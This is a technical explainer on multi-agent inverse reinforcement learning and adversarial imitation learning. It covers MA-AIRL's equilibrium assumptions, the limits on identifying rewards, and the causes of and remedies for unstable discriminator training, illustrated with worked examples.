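Maximum likelihood infers rewards by finding those that make the recorded actions most probable. In a Nash equilibrium, agents never take an action with a lower expected return than another available action. If even one recorded action is suboptimal under a reward function, the whole recording has likelihood zero, so a reward function that explains 9,999 of 10,000 recorded steps gets the same likelihood as one that explains none.

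Single-agent AIRL avoids this by assuming that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, so small mistakes are more common than large ones. The counterpart in game theory is the logistic quantal response equilibrium (QRE), in which each agent chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(λ × the action's expected return), given that the others behave in the same way. At λ = 0 the agents act at random, and as λ grows they approach best responses. But each agent's probabilities depend on the others', so a QRE is the solution to a set of simultaneous equations. It provides no direct formula for the probability of a demonstration, which maximum likelihood needs.

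This kind of noise also accounts for only some human mistakes. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bergerson, 2021), a review of how such methods handle imperfect demonstrators, separates random noise from systematic bias. One of its examples is a footballer who habitually overrates nearby options. An algorithm that assumes exponential noise would probably infer that this player values short distances for their own sake.

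### Taking turns

Yu and colleagues replace the simultaneous equations with a procedure. In a game with a single move, the procedure starts from any combination of actions. Agent 1 redraws its action, choosing each option with probability proportional to exp(λr₁) given the others' current actions. The other agents then do the same in turn, each using its own reward, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The long-run frequency of each combination is the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium (LSBRE). Every redraw gives every action some chance, so the long-run frequencies do not depend on the starting combination.

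A game with many steps is solved backwards from the last step, which is a single-move game with the agents' rewards as payoffs. At each earlier step, the payoffs also include the expected value of what follows, plus a bonus for randomness.

Suppose the two drivers on the narrow road now each earn 1 for keeping to the same side, whichever it is, and 0 otherwise. With λ = 1, a driver who redraws matches the other's side with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.731. The two sides are interchangeable, so each matching outcome has probability 0.366 and each mismatch 0.134. Each driver keeps left half the time, but two drivers who did so independently would produce all four outcomes equally often.

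| Driver 1 | Driver 2 | LSBRE | Independent policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.366 | 0.25 |
| Right | Right | 0.366 | 0.25 |
| Left | Right | 0.134 | 0.25 |
| Right | Left | 0.134 | 0.25 |

Agents in an LSBRE can therefore coordinate in ways that no set of independent policies can. The drivers act as though each could see the other's choice before making its own.

Yu and colleagues set λ to 1 without loss of generality, because λ appears only multiplied by a reward. The scale of a reward therefore can't be inferred from behaviour. A driver who is twice as erratic behaves exactly like one whose rewards are half as large, so the sizes of two agents' inferred rewards aren't comparable.

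### From likelihood to discriminator

The LSBRE still has no convenient formula in general, because the long-run distribution of the redrawing process is hard to compute. The redrawing rule itself is simple, though. The method therefore replaces the joint probability of the recorded actions with a pseudolikelihood, the product over agents of

P(agent i's action | the state and the other agents' actions)

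The joint probability that two drivers both keep left is 0.366, and the pseudolikelihood of that outcome is 0.731 × 0.731 = 0.534. The pseudolikelihoods of the four outcomes add up to 1.21, so they are not probabilities, but the right rewards maximise the average log pseudolikelihood. If x is the unknown payoff for matching, this average is highest when the predicted matching rate equals the observed 0.731, which gives x = 1.

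Yu and colleagues prove that with enough data this estimate approaches the maximum-likelihood one. Their proof assumes that the long-run distribution obeys every agent's redrawing rule at once. This holds when the agents share a reward, but it can fail when their interests conflict. Suppose a pursuer earns 1 for choosing the same side as an evader, and the evader earns 1 for choosing the other side. The pursuer's rule requires the sides to match 73.1 per cent of the time and the evader's requires 26.9 per cent, so no distribution satisfies both. If the evader always redraws last, the sides match 26.9 per cent of the time. Maximum pseudolikelihood would then assign the pursuer a payoff of −1 for matching, as if both agents wanted to be on different sides, and more data would not correct the error. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can be incompatible, and cite work in which the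 resulting inconsistency is small when the rules are learned from a large dataset. In this example, however, the rules come from the rewards, and the inconsistency is as large as it could be.

One obstacle remains. Over a whole trajectory, the probability of agent i's choices has to be normalised over everything that could have happened, and that sum is intractable in a large environment. As in single-agent AIRL, the learner's policy serves as a sampler for estimating it, and the estimation turns into the training of a discriminator. Writing a for the actions of all the agents, agent i's discriminator is

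Dᵢ(s, a) = exp(fᵢ(s, a)) / (exp(fᵢ(s, a)) + πᵢ(aᵢ|s))

The two sides of the training are

max over f₁, …, fₙ: the sum over i of {E_experts[log Dᵢ(s, a)] + E_learners[log(1 − Dᵢ(s, a))]}

max over π₁, …, πₙ: the sum over i of E_learners[fᵢ(s, a) − log πᵢ(aᵢ|s)]

As before, fᵢ is the sum of a reward estimate, gᵢ, and a shaping term, γhᵢ(s′) − hᵢ(s). The training loop has the same stages as MAGAIL's, and in the experiments it also started from behaviour-cloned policies. In practice, the two methods differ in the form of the discriminator and the reward it produces.

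### Correlated experts, independent learners

The theory describes agent i by πᵢ(aᵢ|a₋ᵢ, s), which depends on the other agents' current actions, while the objectives above use πᵢ(aᵢ|s), which depends only on the state. The state-only policy is the practical choice because agents that act simultaneously can't see one another's actions in advance, but it can't reproduce the LSBRE column of the table.

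It is worth following the two drivers through training. With p and q now standing for the experts' and learners' frequencies of a joint action, substituting the optimal D = p/(p + q) into the formula for Dᵢ gives

exp(fᵢ) = p(a) / π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ|s)

If each learner picks a side by tossing a coin, fᵢ is log(0.731) = −0.31 for a match and log(0.269) = −1.31 for a mismatch. The difference is exactly 1, which is the true payoff difference, so the reward estimate is right even though the learners match only half the time. Training will not improve their coordination, because each learner's partner is equally likely to be on either side, so keeping left and keeping right earn the same on average.

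That calculation gives each discriminator both drivers' actions. In the printed algorithm, however, agent i's discriminator receives only the state, agent i's action and the next state, and Yu and colleagues ran all their experiments in this decentralised form. In the one-move driving game, experts and learners both keep left half the time, so this discriminator converges to fᵢ = log(0.5) for both actions and the reward for matching disappears. In a richer environment, less of this reward may be lost, because the next state often shows what the other agents did. For example, a car that swerves ends up somewhere else. How much less is lost depends on how quickly the other agents' actions show up in the state.

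### How well it imitated

Yu and colleagues used three of the particle tasks from the MAGAIL paper: cooperative navigation, cooperative communication and Keep-Away. They trained the experts on the true rewards and gave the learners 200 episodes of 50 steps each. The table gives returns in the cooperative tasks and their reported spread across random seeds.

| Policy | Navigation | Communication |
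|---|---|---|
| Expert | −43.2 ± 2.7 | −12.71 ± 1.61 |
| MA-AIRL | −47.5 ± 2.5 | −12.73 ± 1.56 |
| MAGAIL | −52.8 ± 3.0 | −12.81 ± 1.60 |
| Random actions | −391.3 ± 10.1 | −125.8 ± 3.5 |

In navigation, MA-AIRL scored 5.3 higher than MAGAIL, about twice the spread, and closed a little over half of the gap between MAGAIL and the expert. That gap was already small. On a scale where random actions score 0 and the expert scores 1, MAGAIL scored 0.97 and MA-AIRL 0.99. In communication, both methods matched the expert, and their scores differed by 0.08, a twentieth of the spread.

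For Keep-Away, Yu and colleagues paired each learned policy with an expert opponent, a harder test than the cloned opponents in the MAGAIL paper. Against the expert adversary, the expert agent earned −6.80, MAGAIL's agent −6.98 and MA-AIRL's −6.79, all with a spread of about 0.3. With the learned policy as the adversary, the expert agent earned −6.92 against MAGAIL's and −7.37 against MA-AIRL's. Yu and colleagues count the lower figure as a win for MA-AIRL, since a good adversary keeps the agent's reward low. However, imitation aims to match the expert, and the lower figure is further from the −6.80 earned against the expert adversary. The gap between the two learned adversaries is the largest in the game, but it is only about one and a half times the spread.

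Yu and colleagues suggest that MAGAIL's policies get worse late in training because its discriminators approach 0.5 and the reward stops being informative. But the objective for MA-AIRL's policies, fᵢ − log πᵢ, also flattens to zero as the learners approach the experts. The printed algorithm allows gᵢ as the policy's reward instead, and gᵢ doesn't flatten. No experiment in the paper separates the effect of the new equilibrium from that of a different reward formula. The paper also didn't test MA-AIRL on experts who made deliberate mistakes, the case the new equilibrium was meant for.

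### Correlation with the true rewards

To test reward recovery, Yu and colleagues correlated the learned rewards with the true ones, using gᵢ for MA-AIRL and log Dᵢ for MAGAIL. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and Spearman's measures agreement in ranking. In Keep-Away, the results were:

| Measure | MAGAIL: agent | MAGAIL: adversary | MA-AIRL: agent | MA-AIRL: adversary |
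|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.497 | 0.392 | 0.720 | 0.667 |
| Spearman | 0.424 | 0.653 | 0.534 | 0.907 |

In the cooperative tasks, the Pearson correlation between MAGAIL's rewards and the true ones was 0.556 for navigation and 0.612 for communication, and MA-AIRL's correlations were much higher. During navigation training, MAGAIL's correlation was high at first and then fell steeply, while MA-AIRL's stayed high throughout. The theory predicts this, because a MAGAIL discriminator can distinguish good behaviour from bad only while the learners are still behaving badly.

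MA-AIRL's rewards are clearly the better guide to what the experts wanted, but correlating with the true rewards falls short of recovering them. With a Pearson coefficient of 0.7, a linear function of the inferred rewards explains about half of the variance in the true ones. Even when the coefficient is very high, the inferred rewards can make the error that matters most, ranking the wrong option first. Suppose three courses of action truly earn 0, 9 and 10, and the inferred rewards give them 0, 10 and 9. The correlation is 0.98, but an agent trained on the inferred rewards would choose the second option instead of the third.

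The test can also miss reward shaping. Yu and colleagues compared rewards over whole trajectories, where the shaping terms largely cancel, so a heavily shaped reward could still correlate well with the true reward. The way to detect such shaping is to train new agents on the learned reward in a changed environment, as Fu and colleagues did with the damaged ant. The MA-AIRL paper includes no such experiment.

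Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) later measured the error in the recovered rewards directly, in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*. They built random Markov games with three players, 512 states and five actions. Each agent had its own intrinsic reward and also gave some weight, positive or negative, to the other agents' rewards. They adapted MA-AIRL to rewards of this form and gave it the demonstrators' noise level. MA-AIRL's error on the weights was 3.3 times that of random guessing, and its error on the intrinsic rewards was 24 times that of their best method.

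Part of that difference comes from the data, since their method used several groupings of the agents and MA-AIRL used only one. When their best method also had a single group, MA-AIRL's error on the intrinsic rewards was still about three times as large. A simpler method of theirs did even better with one group, but unlike MA-AIRL, it had the advantage of assuming that the demonstrators play a QRE, which is how Villin and Dimitrakakis generated the demonstrations. The result is strong evidence against trusting MA-AIRL's rewards in general-sum games, though it comes from one adaptation of the method in small artificial worlds.

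### What one set of partners can reveal

A better algorithm would solve only part of the problem, because different rewards can produce identical behaviour. Shaping is one cause. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard theorem that shaping is the only cause for a single agent that follows the exponential rule in one environment. AIRL's proof that splitting f removes the shaping does not carry over to MA-AIRL. Partners who randomise break the proof's condition on transitions, and gᵢ depends on the agent's action, so it can absorb shaping that hᵢ was supposed to remove.

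Other agents add a second ambiguity, which *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) illustrates with a stag hunt. Two hunters can each go for a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare, which takes one. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. An observer who only sees them hunt stag learns only that neither would gain by being the only one to switch. The observations are equally compatible with a game in which both lose by hunting hare together and the second equilibrium doesn't exist.

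Assuming noisy experts rules out some of these alternatives. But in a QRE, an agent responds to the average payoff of each action over what its partners might do, so only those averages can be inferred from its behaviour. If two players have five actions each, a player's choice probabilities give only four independent equations for the 25 entries in its payoff table.

This matters for MA-AIRL because real experts who act simultaneously look more like a QRE than an LSBRE. If the two drivers earn 2.31 for matching, there is a QRE in which each independently keeps left with probability 0.8. Beside such a partner, left earns 1.85 on average and right earns 0.46, which makes left four times as likely under the exponential rule. If MA-AIRL is trained until the learners match these experts exactly, p equals q and fᵢ becomes log πᵢ. This is −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right, so the inferred reward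 favours left whatever the partner does. Beside a partner who always keeps right, a driver would still keep left 80 per cent of the time under the inferred reward, but would keep right 91 per cent of the time under the true payoffs. This error occurs even with unlimited data, perfect training and discriminators that see both drivers' actions.

The same game has two more QREs, one in which both drivers usually keep right and one in which each driver picks either side half the time. Entropy regularisation, the randomness bonus behind QRE, makes the equilibrium unique in two-player zero-sum games, and in other games if the agents are noisy enough, but not in this one. Freihaut and Ramponi treat it as making the equilibrium unique, as do Villin and Dimitrakakis. Inference can go ahead despite the multiple equilibria, because the observed policies still satisfy the QRE equations, but new agents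 trained on the inferred rewards may settle on a different equilibrium from the experts'.

MA-AIRL assumes that the experts' policies form a unique LSBRE. In a single-move game the LSBRE is always unique, but the experts must still behave as if they had redrawn their actions long enough to forget any convention they started with. With the narrow road's original payoffs, 2 each for keeping left and 1 each for keeping right, both drivers keep left in 61 per cent of meetings under the LSBRE and both keep right in 22 per cent. Drivers who always keep right therefore do not fit the model under their true payoffs. Fitting the pseudolikelihood to their demonstrations would still show that right is the better reply to right, but it would give no information about the payoff for both keeping left, because no demonstration contains a partner on that side.

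Yu and colleagues report that MA-AIRL inferred strongly correlated rewards for the agents in the cooperative tasks, without any input indicating that the agents were cooperating. This is encouraging for those tasks, but it would be unsafe to rely on the inferred rewards as a general test for cooperation. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) note, in summarising the work on feasible rewards, that behaviour alone can leave open whether a game is cooperative or competitive.

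### Adding assumptions

Stronger assumptions about the rewards can make them identifiable. Freihaut and Ramponi prove that in a two-player zero-sum game the reward is identifiable up to a constant if it is a sum of one term for each player's action. This assumption rules out the driving game and any other game where the value of an action depends on the partner's action.

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) allows such interactions but requires the payoff to be a weighted sum of known features. For a single-move zero-sum game with m actions for one player and n for the other, the observed QRE gives m + n − 2 linear equations in the unknown weights. The weights are identifiable if and only if the number of independent equations equals the number of weights. If each player has five actions, at most eight weights can be identified. When the condition fails,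 the method returns the whole set of payoffs consistent with the data, which shows the remaining ambiguity in a way that MA-AIRL's single reward function does not.

Their equations treat the experts' level of rationality as known. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) drops that assumption for competitive games and infers rationality and rewards together. *DIML* (2026) infers the shared mechanism that turns all the agents' actions into payoffs. It does not infer their private rewards, on the grounds that these are poorly determined without extra structure.

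To get more out of each demonstration, Tian, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rotate and reflect recorded trajectories and train the discriminators of methods such as MA-AIRL on both the originals and the new versions. If rotating the whole scene by 90 degrees also rotates the right actions by 90 degrees, the rotated trajectories are valid examples that need no new recording. They prove that adding these examples cannot increase the worst-case error in the estimated set of feasible rewards. The method needs fewer demonstrations, but the rewards remain ambiguous because the feasible set still includes shaping terms, however many examples are available.

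### Changing the partners

The more promising remedy is to observe the same agent with different partners. New partners change the transition probabilities the agent faces, so a reward that explains its behaviour with one partner may fail to explain it with another. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing a selfish agent in two groups is enough to determine its reward up to a constant, provided the groups change the transitions in sufficiently different ways. If agents also care about one another, each has to appear in two such groups. One extra agent and three groups can be enough for this. The proof assumes that an agent's intrinsic reward depends only on the state and its own action, and that the agents know one another's rewards.

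Villin and Dimitrakakis tested the idea in a simulated kitchen with three mildly spiteful cooks, two of whom worked at a time. Each method had 1,000 demonstrations. The error on the cooks' intrinsic rewards was 0.225 when all the demonstrations came from one pair and 0.016 when they were spread over all three pairs, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. The more accurate rewards also helped when training an artificial cook to help a human-like one to a chosen degree, reducing the error in how well the human-like cook fared from 0.330 to 0.025. Villin and Dimitrakakis did not extend MA-AIRL to several groups, so it is unknown how much it would gain from such data.

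Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi study how much a leader needs to know about a follower's reward. The leader commits to a policy and the follower responds, as when rangers plan their patrols and poachers react. The leader needs to know the reward only well enough to choose a good policy. But they construct games in which no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal choice from passive observations of the follower's response to one fixed leader policy, however many observations it has.

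Their remedy is for the leader to vary its policy, choosing each new policy for the information it is likely to produce. On the narrow road, a driver could keep left for a while and then keep right, and the other driver's replies would reveal payoffs that stay hidden when the first driver never changes sides. After K observations, the leader's loss from using the inferred reward shrinks as 1/√K, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the loss takes about four times as many observations. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. In a simulated anti-poaching game, the method roughly matched or beat every alternative they tried, including some that learned from experts already playing an equilibrium.

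*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a single expert. Its method chooses the environments in which to request demonstrations and needs far fewer demonstrations to learn a reward that transfers. Both approaches require the learner to control either its own policy beside a live partner or the environment in which the expert acts. MA-AIRL learns from a fixed set of recordings, so it has neither kind of control. The guarantees of Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi also cover only single-move games with known features. Those researchers list games that unfold over many states, the kind MA-AIRL was built for, as an open problem.

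## Why is training unstable, and what has made it steadier?

The theory of MAGAIL and MA-AIRL describes the policies and discriminators at the end of a successful run, but training may not reach that point. Even with one agent, the learner's score can swing throughout training, or reach the expert's level and then drop. Two runs that differ only in their random seed can finish with very different scores. The instability comes partly from training two networks against each other, partly from the way the discriminator's output becomes a reward, and partly from the presence of other learners. Each problem has its own remedies, but researchers have tested several of them only with a single agent.

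### Circling the solution

Suppose a learner driver chooses only a speed t, and the expert drives at speed t*. The discriminator is a single number w, the penalty for each unit of speed. The learner's penalty then exceeds the expert's by

w(t − t*)

Training adjusts w to raise this quantity and t to lower it. The solution is t = t* and w = 0, where the learner drives like the expert and speed carries no penalty. With gradient steps of 0.1, each round makes two changes at once:

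- t becomes t − 0.1w
- w becomes w + 0.1(t − t*)

The distance from the solution is √((t − t*)² + w²). Substituting the new values shows that this distance grows by a factor of √1.01 each round, so after 100 rounds it is 1.64 times its initial value.

The driver overshoots because w keeps growing as long as the speed is too high. This makes w largest just as the speed reaches t*, so the driver keeps slowing down. Once the speed drops below t*, w starts to fall, but by the time it reaches zero the speed is well below t*. Smaller steps make the spiral wind outwards more slowly, but they don't reverse it. If the speed and w are updated in turn, each using the other's latest value, the spiral closes into a loop that gets no nearer to the solution.

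*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) studied an example of the same kind for generative adversarial networks (GANs), which generate images and other data and are the source of GAIL's discriminator. It found that alternating updates circle the solution in stable cycles, according to a survey, *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018). The example matters because real data usually occupy a thin slice of the space of possible data, so real and generated samples may barely overlap.

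A small penalty on w stops the circling. If training adjusts w to raise w(t − t*) − w²/2, the second update becomes 0.9w + 0.1(t − t*). Starting from w = 0 and a speed one unit too high, the distance falls to about 0.8 per cent of its starting value after 100 rounds. The penalty acts like friction on a pendulum, because w decays as the driver approaches the right speed.

In a neural network, the counterpart of w is the slope of the discriminator's output with respect to its inputs, and a penalty on this slope is called a gradient penalty. Mescheder and colleagues proved that simple gradient penalties, applied to either the real or the generated data, make GAN training converge if it starts close enough to the solution and takes small enough steps. However, training with WGAN-GP, a popular version that pushes the slope towards 1 instead of 0, does not converge on their example, where the slope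 has to be 0 at the solution.

Imitation learning papers use the same name for both kinds of penalty. Chirra and colleagues cite the WGAN-GP version in their single-agent experiments. In *MAAIP*, Younes, Kijak and colleagues (2023) used MAGAIL to train pairs of simulated fighters, with a penalty that pushed the slope towards 0. They did not run the same training without the penalty, so its effect with two agents remains unmeasured.

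### Pulling the discriminator back

In *C-GAIL*, Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) analysed single-agent GAIL with control theory, which studies how to steer a changing system to a chosen state and keep it there. They wrote equations for how the discriminator and the policy change during training, then asked whether training would stay at the desired state, where the policy equals the expert's and the discriminator's output, D, is 0.5 everywhere.

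A learner that starts at the desired state will move away from it if the objective includes an entropy bonus. The discriminator's reward there is the same for every action, so only the bonus acts on the policy, making it more random. The resulting shift can be small. Suppose the driver being imitated brakes at an amber light 90 per cent of the time. If this is treated as a single decision with an ideal discriminator, the learner settles at braking 86 per cent of the time with an entropy weight of 0.1, and 89.6 per cent with a weight of 0.01. Settling at a slightly wrong point is a different problem from oscillating around the right one. Ho and Ermon also set the weight to zero on all but one of their tasks, so the bonus explains little of any instability there. With a weight of zero, the desired state is an equilibrium, but the learner can still circle it, as in the speeding driver example.

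The remedy in C-GAIL adds a correction to each of the two updates. The discriminator's correction subtracts this term from its objective:

(k/2)(D − 0.5)²

Luo and colleagues proved that, with both corrections, training returns to the desired state from any point close enough to it. The proof covers a simplified "one-step" version of GAIL, in which the policy doesn't affect which states come up. The policy's correction also requires the expert's action probabilities, which the learner is trying to find. The practical algorithm therefore corrects only the discriminator, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that it has no guarantee even in the one-step setting. It also doesn't remove the displacement caused by the entropy bonus, because the extra term has no effect where D is 0.5.

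Where expert and learner behaviour overlap, the log loss already pulls D towards 0.5 as the learner approaches the expert. In the one-step setting, the practical correction strengthens this pull by a fraction k/4 near the solution. Luo and colleagues tried k = 0.1, 1 and 10, which strengthen it by 2.5, 25 and 250 per cent, and report that all three gave faster and steadier training than plain GAIL. An increase of 2.5 per cent is unlikely to make much difference, so the idealised equations probably miss part of the correction's effect in a neural network.

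In the experiments, the correction made training clearly steadier. Most of them added it to GAIL-DAC, a version of GAIL that stores and reuses past experience, and trained on simulated control tasks with four demonstrations. The range of oscillation fell about tenfold on the "ant" task and more than threefold on a two-legged walker. The ant's final return rose from 3,268 to 4,239, and the standard deviation across runs fell from 1,301 to 43. On all five tasks, the distance between the states the learner visited and those the expert visited more than halved by the end of training.

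Steadier training did not always raise the return. When Luo and colleagues also added the correction to a variant of GAIL with a diffusion model in its discriminator, the ant's return fell from 5,143 to 4,207 and the half-cheetah's from 5,362 to 4,837. Both changes count as better imitation because they brought the learner closer to the expert's returns of 4,228 and 4,463. On Atari games, the correction improved four of five scores, but in Pong the learner averaged 0.34 while the expert scored 21.32. Plain BC, which has no discriminator to stabilise, matched or exceeded the average return of corrected GAIL on four of five control tasks, though its results varied more. All of these tests used a single learner.

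### When the discriminator gives little signal

A discriminator can also produce a reward that is almost flat. Early in training, the learner's behaviour is so unlike the expert's that the discriminator separates them with near certainty. Suppose D is 0.001 for one state-action pair and 0.0001 for another. The second is about ten times less expert-like, but GAIL's rewards for the two are 0.0010 and 0.0001, a difference that noise can easily hide. AIRL's rewards of −6.9 and −9.2 preserve the difference, but they rely on the discriminator being accurate about pairs that the expert almost never visits.

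The usual remedy is to limit how confident the discriminator can become. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) compared ways of doing this in a large single-agent study that also varied learning rates and reward formulas. Chirra and colleagues later used settings from that study to train GAIL on three small arcade games. In the table, 0 is the score of random play and 1 is the expert's score.

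| Restraint on the discriminator | Asterix | Breakout | Space Invaders | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 1.44 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

Weight decay favours small network weights, the entropy bonus rewards uncertain classifications, and spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can amplify its input. The discriminator without regularisation has the highest average only because of Asterix, where the learner outscored the expert. On the other two games, the entropy bonus and the gradient penalty did better. The best regulariser evidently depends on the task, and a poorly chosen one can give worse results than using no regulariser.

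Evidence from multi-agent training is limited. Jeon and colleagues replaced the weight penalty in the released MA-AIRL code with an entropy bonus on the discriminators. They report much better imitation and rewards, but give no figures for the comparison.

The reward signal also weakens late in training, when D is close to 0.5 everywhere. The remaining differences in reward are then mostly estimation error, and further updates push the policy in arbitrary directions. This does little damage if training stops there. But D can also be close to 0.5 because the discriminator is too weak to detect the policy's remaining mistakes, so an output near 0.5 doesn't show that the policy matches the experts. The correlation between MAGAIL's rewards and the true ones fades because of this loss of signal.

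### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

GAIL's reward, log(1 + p/q), is positive for every state-action pair. This matters when the learner's actions can end the episode. It is harmless in tasks of fixed length, because adding a constant to the reward at each step raises every episode's total equally.

Suppose experts complete a merge in ten steps. A learner that also takes ten steps, and visits each state-action pair as often as they do, earns 0.69 per step, or 6.9 in total. If it first waits beside the gap for ten steps, in state-action pairs it visits four times as often as the experts do, it earns another log(1 + 1/4) = 0.22 per step, which adds 2.2 to the total. The reward for waiting shrinks as the learner waits more, but it never becomes negative.

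The alternative formula log D has the opposite bias. Its reward is negative at every step, so a learner can increase its total reward by ending the episode early, even by crashing. AIRL's reward can take either sign, but it tends to be negative early in training, when most of what the learner does is rare among experts. Chirra and colleagues found that AIRL's formula and log D both did poorly on arcade games where episodes can end early. They think this is probably because mostly negative rewards encouraged the agents to end their games early.

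Researchers have used both formulas with MAGAIL. Because the particle tasks have a fixed length, this bias cannot explain differences between methods on them. But in a driving simulator where a crash removes a car, GAIL's formula would encourage a struggling learner to stay on the road, while log D would encourage it to leave.

Discriminator-actor-critic (DAC), the single-agent method behind GAIL-DAC, deals with the problem by treating the end of an episode as a separate state. Jeon and colleagues explain that ordinary algorithms implicitly assign zero value to whatever follows the end, whereas DAC learns this value through the discriminator. If experts finish sooner than the learner, the finished state is more common in the expert data, so the learner earns a reward for reaching it.

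### Searching for a better formula

The standard reward formulas come from measures of the distance between two distributions, which don't account for how training proceeds. Chirra and colleagues instead searched for a formula by trial and error. They started with four known formulas and had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, combine pairs of them into new ones, written as code. For each candidate, they trained a policy to convergence and measured the distance between its behaviour and the expert's. They used the best candidates to produce the next generation. The search tried 200 formulas in about three hours, all on a simplified version of Space Invaders.

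With x = log(p/q), the winning formula was

0.5 × sigmoid(x) × (tanh(x) + 1)

If u = p/q, this simplifies to u³ / ((1 + u)(1 + u²)). The table compares it with the standard formulas, starting with the three cases used to introduce GAIL and AIRL.

| Expert's frequency ÷ learner's | GAIL's reward | AIRL's reward | Searched formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
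| 0.625 | 0.49 | −0.47 | 0.11 |
| 0.135 | 0.13 | −2.00 | 0.002 |

The last row shows a log ratio of −2, which Chirra and colleagues associate with nearly random behaviour. GAIL gives a pair with this ratio 18 per cent of the reward it gives a perfectly matched pair, while the searched formula gives it less than 1 per cent. They argue that GAIL's rewards for poor behaviour add noise, and that the searched formula filters out this noise while still distinguishing between moderately good actions. To support this, they tested the formula's two factors separately. Each factor also ranges from 0 to 1, but gives more reward to poor behaviour and did worse than the product.

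Compared with GAIL, the best of the standard formulas, the new formula reduced the distance to the expert's behaviour by 20 per cent and raised the normalised return by 12.5 per cent on the game used for the search. It also outperformed all the standard formulas on two other arcade games. On five simulated control tasks it had the highest mean, but its median was slightly below AIRL's. A second search on the same game produced formulas of a similar shape, which suggests that the first result was not due to chance.

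The new formula's advantage over GAIL depends on how the discriminator is restrained. With a gradient penalty, which was also used during the search, the formula averaged 0.85 on the three games and GAIL averaged 0.73. With an entropy bonus, the formula averaged 0.61 and GAIL 0.73, and GAIL was also ahead with no restraint. The formula's output is always positive, so it keeps GAIL's bias towards long episodes. The tests would not have revealed this bias, because surviving longer is usually good in the arcade games and episodes in the control tasks had a fixed length.

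Chirra and colleagues tested only single agents, and the upper limit of 1 on the reward could be a drawback in a group. In the earlier example, two learners each keep right one time in ten while the experts always do. Their average reward for keeping right is 0.46 under GAIL but only 0.10 under the searched formula, which gives at most 1 for their rare successes. The incentive to coordinate is therefore weaker unless the algorithm rescales its rewards.

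### When the other agents are learning too

Extra learners can make the circling worse. Suppose the speeding example has n drivers who start equally far above t*, and the discriminator applies a single penalty w to their total speed. Each driver adjusts to w, and w changes with their total speed, so they overshoot together. The distance from the solution grows over 100 rounds by a factor of 1.64 with one driver, 2.69 with two and 117 with ten. The penalty w²/2, which nearly eliminated the distance for one driver, leaves ten drivers on a loop that neither grows nor shrinks. With more than ten, they spiral outwards again. Giving each driver a separate w would remove the interaction. Real discriminators are far more complicated, but the example shows why a restraint tuned on one agent may be too weak for a group.

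The discriminator's task also changes faster, because its examples of learner behaviour come from all the current policies, and each of them changes in every round. If every learner raises its probability of some action from 0.50 to 0.55, that action becomes 10 per cent more common for each learner. For a centralised discriminator with eight independent learners, the case in which all eight choose the action becomes 2.1 times as common, and with 16 learners the case in which all 16 choose it becomes 4.6 times as common. The old estimate of p/q for that case is wrong by the same factor, even though each policy changed only slightly. Trust region methods limit the size of each policy's update, but they don't limit the change in the group's behaviour to the same extent.

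Credit is also harder to assign. When one discriminator scores all agents' actions together, a learner that behaves exactly like its expert can receive a low reward because of a partner's mistake. Restricting the discriminator to local observations doesn't fully prevent this, because those observations can include the partners. In simulated traffic, Guo, Wu and colleagues (*DecompGAIL*, 2025) found that a car's discriminator scores varied more as the number of neighbours in the input increased.

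A remedy that makes training steadier for one agent can fail with two. Earlier work on a single simulated character replaced GAIL's log loss, which flattens out when the discriminator is certain, with a least-squares loss that does not, and training became steadier. When Younes and colleagues made the same change for pairs of fighters, the interactions got worse and the fighters repeated the same few moves more often. They suggest that the least-squares problem is hard to solve while the opponent keeps changing. This explanation is untested. They judged the results from the animations, and the change of loss also changed the reward formula.

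Younes and colleagues report more convincing fights when they introduced the difficulties in stages, though again without a numerical comparison. When the fighters had an additional goal, such as moving in a given direction, the policies first learned from recordings of individual people. The reward for realistic interaction came next, and the reward for the goal last.

### Reusing experience: MA-DAAC

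Jeon and colleagues developed multi-agent discriminator-actor-attention-critic (MA-DAAC) to make adversarial imitation work with more agents and less interaction. It keeps MA-AIRL's form of discriminator but changes how the critics learn and which samples the discriminators train on.

The critics share an attention mechanism. To estimate how well agent i will do, the critic computes a weight for each other agent from both agents' observations and actions, and then takes a weighted average of what it has encoded about them. The size of this summary stays the same however many agents there are. The policy update compares the value of agent i's action with the average value of its alternatives while the other agents' actions stay fixed:

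Aᵢ = Qᵢ(o, a) − the sum over aᵢ′ of πᵢ(aᵢ′|oᵢ) × Qᵢ(o, aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)

Here o contains all agents' observations, and Qᵢ is the critic's estimate of future reward. As with MAGAIL's critics, agent i therefore gets less credit or blame for what its partners do.

MA-DAAC also stores past steps and trains on random samples of them, whereas MAGAIL and MA-AIRL use each batch once and discard it. The store holds 1.25 million steps, which covers all of training on the small tasks and the most recent half on Rover Tower, the task in which towers direct rovers by sending messages. The discriminators train on the same store, so they compare the experts with a mixture of old and new policies that changes little with each round of updates.

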